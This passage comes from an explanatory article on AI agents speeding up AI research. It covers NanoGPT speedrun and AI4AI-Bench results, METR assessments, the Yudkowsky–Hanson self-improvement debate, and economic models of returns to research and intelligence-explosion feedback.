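| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.7% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 also ran for three times as long as Opus 5. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps and Opus 5 had reached 3,045. Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps at that point, so this 35-step gap is too small to show that either model was better.

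The winning ideas were similar across models. They included better ways to rescale each update to the parameters, upper and lower limits on the size of parameters and updates, schedules that keep the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the parameters near the end of training. All resemble published methods, and Prime Intellect found nothing fundamentally new in any run.

The best agents stood out for how they ran experiments. They repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed, while weaker agents rejected ideas after one unlucky run or a run spoiled by their own bug. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that each made training worse alone but helped together. Kimi K3 removed two components that had given it an earlier record, because a later change had made them unnecessary.

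GPT-5.5 did far worse in August than in the spring, when it reached 2,950 steps. It had much less time and computing power in August, but it had also lost access to other people's proposals. Fable 5's result is therefore more impressive than the 2% gain in the spring, even though it did not set a record. Part of Fable 5's lead may come from a later training cutoff, since a newer model can have been trained on more of the published research.

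### Changing how a model learns

Unlike an optimizer contest, *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) let agents choose what to work on in ten research codebases, for tasks such as fine-tuning a language model, training an agent to solve puzzles, and shrinking a model by removing parameters. Each agent had four hours on one graphics processor to improve the training code. The researchers then ran the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and measured the quality of the resulting model.

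A score of 0.1 means that the new code matched the original, and 1 means a perfect model. The average across 290 attempts was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average of any system, 0.250, which is a sixth of the way from the original's score to a perfect one. In 124 attempts the agent scored below 0.1, meaning it made the code worse or returned nothing usable. However, a perfect score is impossible in the parameter-removal task, because it requires predicting every word of a text with certainty.

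Of the 263 submissions that the researchers could classify, 141 kept the learning method and changed how long training ran, the learning rate, or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed the learning method, for example the loss, the update rule or the data. They averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Chi and colleagues caution that stronger models made such changes more often, so the difference is partly due to the models' skill. Higher reasoning effort raised the share of submissions that changed the learning method from 8% to 64%.

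The most successful changes exploited something particular to the task. In the puzzle task, the original code used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Several agents instead generated puzzles, worked out the best move at each step, and trained the model to imitate those moves. This raised the share of puzzles solved from 17% to 100%, but it works only for tasks where a program can already find the best move.

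AI4AI-Bench keeps the time limit fixed and measures quality, so its scores are not speedups. Converting them to speedups would require measuring how long the original code takes to reach the same quality, if it ever does.

### Speed tests before release

AI companies run similar tests on new models and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. Prime Intellect compares two of these tests with its own runs. Anthropic's test has the model speed up a small training program that runs only on CPUs. OpenAI's test, reported in the GPT-5.6 Sol system card, uses the main NanoGPT speedrun, on one H100 for less than a day.

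METR, which contributes to some of Anthropic's system cards, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of the contest called the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun (METR, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2's strong performance on the same task was a main reason METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

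On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's results for a wider set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR's earlier tests had found that the length of the tasks the best models can complete, measured by how long they take people, was doubling every four months. The new tests include much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The agents METR ran on the speedrun in July are therefore probably well behind the best now available.

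AI agents have made less progress on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a new Epoch AI benchmark.

Agents may achieve more with a person directing them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with the help of a randomly assigned model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold gain is the human time saved by using one model instead of the other. It does not measure how much faster the script became or how people would have done without AI.

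### Do the gains hold in larger training runs?

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is the only one of these projects with a published test of agents' changes on a second, larger model. Fortune (2026) reports that in March Karpathy let an agent experiment for two days on the training code for a small language model, and that it found 20 helpful changes in about 700 experiments. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) adds that the small model had 12 layers and that the changes also helped a 24-layer model. The time the larger model took to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

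The changes therefore still worked at twice the depth, unlike many tricks found at small scale. Karpathy would have to measure the gain at several model sizes to find out whether it grows, shrinks or stays the same. Chi and colleagues also cite a finding that autoresearch's edits behave like a search over settings, and that standard tuning software outperforms autoresearch.

The speedrun uses far less computation than commercial training. At their peak 16-bit rate, eight H100s could perform about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations in 86 seconds. Training the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model, took about 8 × 10²³, over a million times as many. Gundlach and colleagues traced most past progress to changes whose benefit grows with scale. Such changes cannot be identified from the speedrun because it is run at a single small size.

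Some of the agents' changes, such as faster kernels and data loading, give constant-factor speedups. Changes to the optimizer or the schedule are harder to classify because the best settings vary with model size.

| Work | Models tested | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel records by Locus and Aster | 124 million parameters | Constant-factor |
| Records by Hiverge and Station | 124 million parameters | Untested at scale |
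| METR's runs | 124 million parameters | Constant-factor for data loading, otherwise untested at scale |
| Prime Intellect's runs | 124 million parameters | Untested at scale, and measured in steps |
| Autoresearch | 12 and 24 layers | Carried over to one larger size, growth untested |
| AI4AI-Bench | One starting point per task, up to about 7 billion parameters | Better models, untested at scale |
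| System-card speed tests | Small training programs | Untested at scale |

Prime Intellect has little confidence that methods from this kind of speedrun would scale or be used in real training. Muon is the main example of a speedrun method that did, but humans invented it, and its advantage does not seem to grow with model size.

Evidence from the largest training runs is harder to interpret. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examine figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Agents may have contributed, but larger runs and better data also lower the loss, so the trend alone cannot show how much of the acceleration, if any, came from agents.

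Anthropic gave METR confidential data on its training runs this autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), partly because it could help competitors.

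## What does the record imply for AI that speeds up AI research?

AI that speeds up AI research will cause ever-faster progress only if each improvement makes enough further improvement possible. Constant-factor gains can be enough if new ones keep coming, and an asymptotic gain can fall short if computing power stays fixed. The most detailed public calculation, from September 2026, gives a very rough estimate that this feedback is about 60% as strong as it needs to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself. The feedback is probably getting stronger.

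### A compiler that compiles itself

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. One of Yudkowsky's examples was an optimizing compiler written in the language it compiles. Compiling it with its own optimizer makes it run faster, say by a factor of 3.3, the average speedup Scott measured for integer programs. But the faster compiler applies the same rewrites as before, so compiling its source code again produces exactly the same program, with no further speedup. GCC's developers use this fact to test their compiler. The standard build compiles GCC with itself twice and reports an error if the results differ.

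*Recursive Self-improvement* (The Daily Omnivore, 2015) argues that an optimized compiler will never find optimizations that earlier versions missed. A self-improving AI would have to understand the purpose of each part of its design and invent better parts. Improving such an AI would make it both faster and better at finding further improvements.

A superoptimizer is an intermediate case, because a faster one can search more candidates in the same time. But by Bansal and Aiken's counts, going from two instructions to three multiplies the number of useful candidates by about 2,600, so a superoptimizer would have to make itself that much faster to search one instruction further in the same time. Superoptimizers have made whole programs only a few percent faster, so one that repeatedly optimized itself would stop improving almost immediately.

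### EURISKO and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky also discussed EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* quotes Yudkowsky's description of it as perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. EURISKO worked with rules of thumb, some of which could change other rules or themselves. It reportedly designed good circuits and won a war-game championship, though Lenat gave it only about 40% of the credit for the win.

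EURISKO eventually stopped finding useful changes, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thought this was because its changes came from simple rules and trial and error, so they did little to help it find more. A smarter system might behave very differently. In his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process that can improve other processes should either stall or take off when applied to itself, and that progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

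Hanson replied that tools have always helped people improve other tools. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects the posts, he argues that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that only three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but its tools did not make it radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

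Hanson also took a different lesson from EURISKO. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his summary of Lenat's view that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that researchers overrated architecture.

Later evidence supports parts of both positions. Language models became useful after training on enormous amounts of human knowledge, although people didn't have to enter it by hand, as Lenat had expected they would. The agents in the NanoGPT experiments also relied heavily on ideas that people had posted. But the AI systems of autumn 2026 found algorithms that no person had published, something a self-compiling compiler could never do.

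### Speeding up part of the research cycle

Even a very capable AI has a limited effect if it speeds up only part of the work. Suppose coding takes three weeks of a ten-week research cycle. If AI reduced the coding time to zero, the other seven weeks would remain, so the cycle would be only 10/7, or 1.43, times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. If a share p of the cycle becomes s times faster,

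overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of the cycle that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if that share runs 10 times faster | Limit if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) describes how this can produce a temporary "growth spurt". AI quickly improves the parts of model training it is good at, and then the other parts account for nearly all the remaining cost. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If kernels already run at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed, further improvements can at most double their speed.

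The limit on the overall speedup rises as AI takes over more of the cycle. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If those were shares of the cycle's length, the limit would have risen from 1.01 times to 1.35 times. METR estimates that Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, which is above that limit, but AI also helps people with much of the other 74%.

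### When progress accelerates and when it fades

If AI does all the research, no human share remains to limit the speedup. Progress could still slow down, because improvements get harder to find. Economists describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to model economic growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of A = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ.

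A is software efficiency, meaning how much a given amount of computing power can achieve. I is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The larger β is, the more quickly improvements get harder to find. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because they duplicate each other's work.

Suppose research input and efficiency both grow at steady rates. The right-hand side then has to stay constant, so the rise in I^λ must exactly cancel the fall in A^(−β). This requires

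λ × (growth rate of I) = β × (growth rate of A).

Efficiency therefore grows λ/β times as fast as research input. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort, so each doubling of research input produces r doublings of efficiency. Cumulative input gives the same r, because under steady growth it doubles as often as yearly input.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so I is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

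growth rate of A = c·A^(λ−β).

If r is above 1, then λ is larger than β, and the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for recent gains in training efficiency:

| Case | λ | β | r | 2nd doubling, months | 5th | 9th | All nine |
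|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three AI subfields | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 17 |
| Break-even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 41 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 52 |
| Steeply diminishing returns | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 9 | 72 | 1,152 | 2,300 |

In the first case, progress is more than ten times as fast after 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks. In the last case, the nine doublings take 192 years.

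The equation cannot hold forever, because in the first case infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues expect r to eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits.

### Constant-factor gains can compound

AI that finds only constant-factor speedups could still set off a feedback loop, because the equation for r depends on how much efficiency improves, regardless of whether any single gain grows with input size. The 77 NanoGPT records each sped up training by only about 4.6% on average, but together they made it 31 times faster.

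Repeated constant-factor gains in chip speed could accelerate progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Each gain is a factor of two, but the model reaches infinite speed after four years.

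Actual chip-making has not accelerated like this, even though each generation of computers helps engineers design the next. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that sustaining Moore's Law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. New manufacturing methods also take time to develop, however fast the computers are.

A compiler that compiles itself stops improving because the second pass adds nothing. A steady supply of new constant-factor speedups would avoid that problem, but tuning one algorithm for one machine soon reaches the hardware's limit, so AI can keep speeding up AI research only with new algorithms, new training methods or better hardware.

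### Asymptotic gains can stall

An asymptotic speedup doesn't guarantee a feedback loop either. At any fixed input size, the speedup is a fixed factor. For matrices with 10,000 rows, an algorithm with exponent 9/4 could be up to about 170 times faster than Strassen's if its constant factor were no larger. That gain would not grow as long as training used matrices of that size.

Using the savings to handle larger matrices does not change this. If the constant factors are 1, an n³ algorithm can handle 10,000 rows in 10¹² operations, while an n^2.25 algorithm can handle about 215,000. This large increase happens once, and any further increase requires more computing power or another discovery.

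Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of the same problem in AI training. Let T be the computing power available for training and A the quality of the algorithms, and suppose capability is

C = min(A, T)·T.

With T = 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there is too little computing power to use the better algorithms. Doubling T would raise the ceiling to 40,000. If training gains behave even partly like this, past progress overstates what AI researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the main reason for concern, because its benefit grows so much with scale.

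However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected to have more computing power every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed supply of computing power would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. Nobody knows how many such algorithms remain to be found.

### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software. They had detailed data for Stockfish but only one long-run growth rate for each of the other fields:

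| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for satisfiability solvers excludes values below 1. Later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues use, have central values from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI, but two of the three ranges also include values below 1.

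The estimates depend heavily on method. For Stockfish, dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research input gives 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full statistical model. Erdil and colleagues measured Stockfish's research input by the number of tests that volunteers' computers ran, so the result may reflect returns to experiments more than returns to researchers. For the other four fields, they counted people who had published on the topic, which may overcount or undercount researchers. They also analyzed productivity in the whole US economy and estimated r at about 0.25. Even with 66 years of data, they could not confirm statistically that more research input had increased productivity growth.

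Chan and colleagues point out biases that could make the estimated returns too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly while the AI subfields were improving, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments and training runs. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. The true return could be higher if a few brilliant researchers can solve problems that a million mediocre ones cannot.

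### Can progress accelerate on fixed hardware?

In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether better software alone could make AI progress faster and faster once AI can do all AI research. They call this a software intelligence explosion, and they found it plausible even if the supply of chips stopped growing. In a follow-up that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

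Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a day of human research corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. At that rate, the chips could do the work of about 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. This assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models.

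The main objection is that researchers need computing power for experiments. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. A thousand times as many researchers might mostly wait for chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor can replace computing power. The following figures assume that both start out equally important and that computing power stays fixed:

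| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 1,000 times as much labor |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labor could easily replace computing power in their baseline model, but hardly at all in a second model that allowed for experiments that grow with the largest training runs.

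One of the main replies to the objection is that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. In the middle case, with an elasticity of 1, research input is the square root of the product of labor and experiments. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, research input doubles and the threshold for acceleration remains r = 1. But developers may use the better software to train more capable models, and experiments may have to grow with those models to be informative. The number of experiments then stays the same, research input rises by a factor of only √2, and the threshold becomes r = 2. Most central estimates of r for AI fall between 1 and 2.

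Smaller experiments could ease the shortage of chips. Scaling laws let researchers predict the results of large runs from much smaller ones, and AI might improve these predictions, but very small experiments can miss gains that grow with scale. AI systems can also make progress without experiments, as they did in the autumn of 2026 when they proved theorems about algorithms. So far, most of those algorithms are probably galactic, meaning they are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice, so they don't free any chips.

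### How long each round takes

The equation for r treats feedback as instantaneous, but an AI has to finish developing its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough.

Large training runs can take three months or more, but in the first case in the table of doubling times, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months. Developers could keep up that pace only by improving models without retraining them from scratch or by making training much shorter. Both are possible to some extent. Companies already improve finished models with additional training and better tools, and more efficient methods reach the same capability sooner.

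A lower limit on generation time would still allow very fast progress. Efficiency that doubled every month, with no further acceleration, would rise 4,096-fold in a year, compared with about sixfold if it doubled every 4.5 months. Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI replaced human researchers, then hold steady at the faster rate, and finally level off.

### How strong the feedback is now

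Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback before full automation. Progress accelerates without further growth in people or computing power if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms).

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. This return covers computing power as well as researchers, so it differs from an r based on labor alone. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Its relationship to computing power gives about 6.5 for the third quantity. The second quantity therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, which means a model one point higher on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least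 about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, this works out at 9% per point, and the feedback has a strength of about

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59.

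The fourfold figure is probably too high because it is self-reported. If the true gain were twofold, the strength would be about 0.28. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the most recent models may contribute more per point.

Feedback below the threshold can still speed progress up considerably. At a strength of 0.59, each improvement leads to another 0.59 of an improvement, which leads to 0.59 of that, and so on. If outside inputs kept growing as before, progress would eventually be 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4, times as fast as without feedback. That speedup is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, though both figures are too uncertain for the agreement to mean much. The calculation also shows how a loop that still includes people can avoid both of the extremes Yudkowsky expected.

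### The evidence on each side in 2026

The best evidence that AI research will accelerate is how quickly AI's role in it has grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months.

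The best evidence against AI speeding up AI research is that agents working alone tend to run out of useful ideas. In METR's speedrun tests, agents' gains flattened after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people kept making progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where agents quickly collect the low-hanging ones and then find little more. Newer models may make more progress before their gains flatten. Shortages of computing power and training data could also slow progress, however good the agents become.

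METR (2026) concluded in July that the evidence for any one bottleneck was not overwhelming, and that it could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and 21 colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also consider an intelligence explosion possible. In forecasts from August 2025, the median AI expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median experienced forecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His prediction is about automating the research, which would not guarantee acceleration if r is below 1.

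An acceleration might also be limited to tasks that a computer can score automatically. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Nearly all the speedups in this history came from such tasks, where a program could time the result, count its operations or check a proof. AI could become much better at finding such speedups while improving more slowly at work that takes longer to judge, such as deciding which research directions are worth years of effort.
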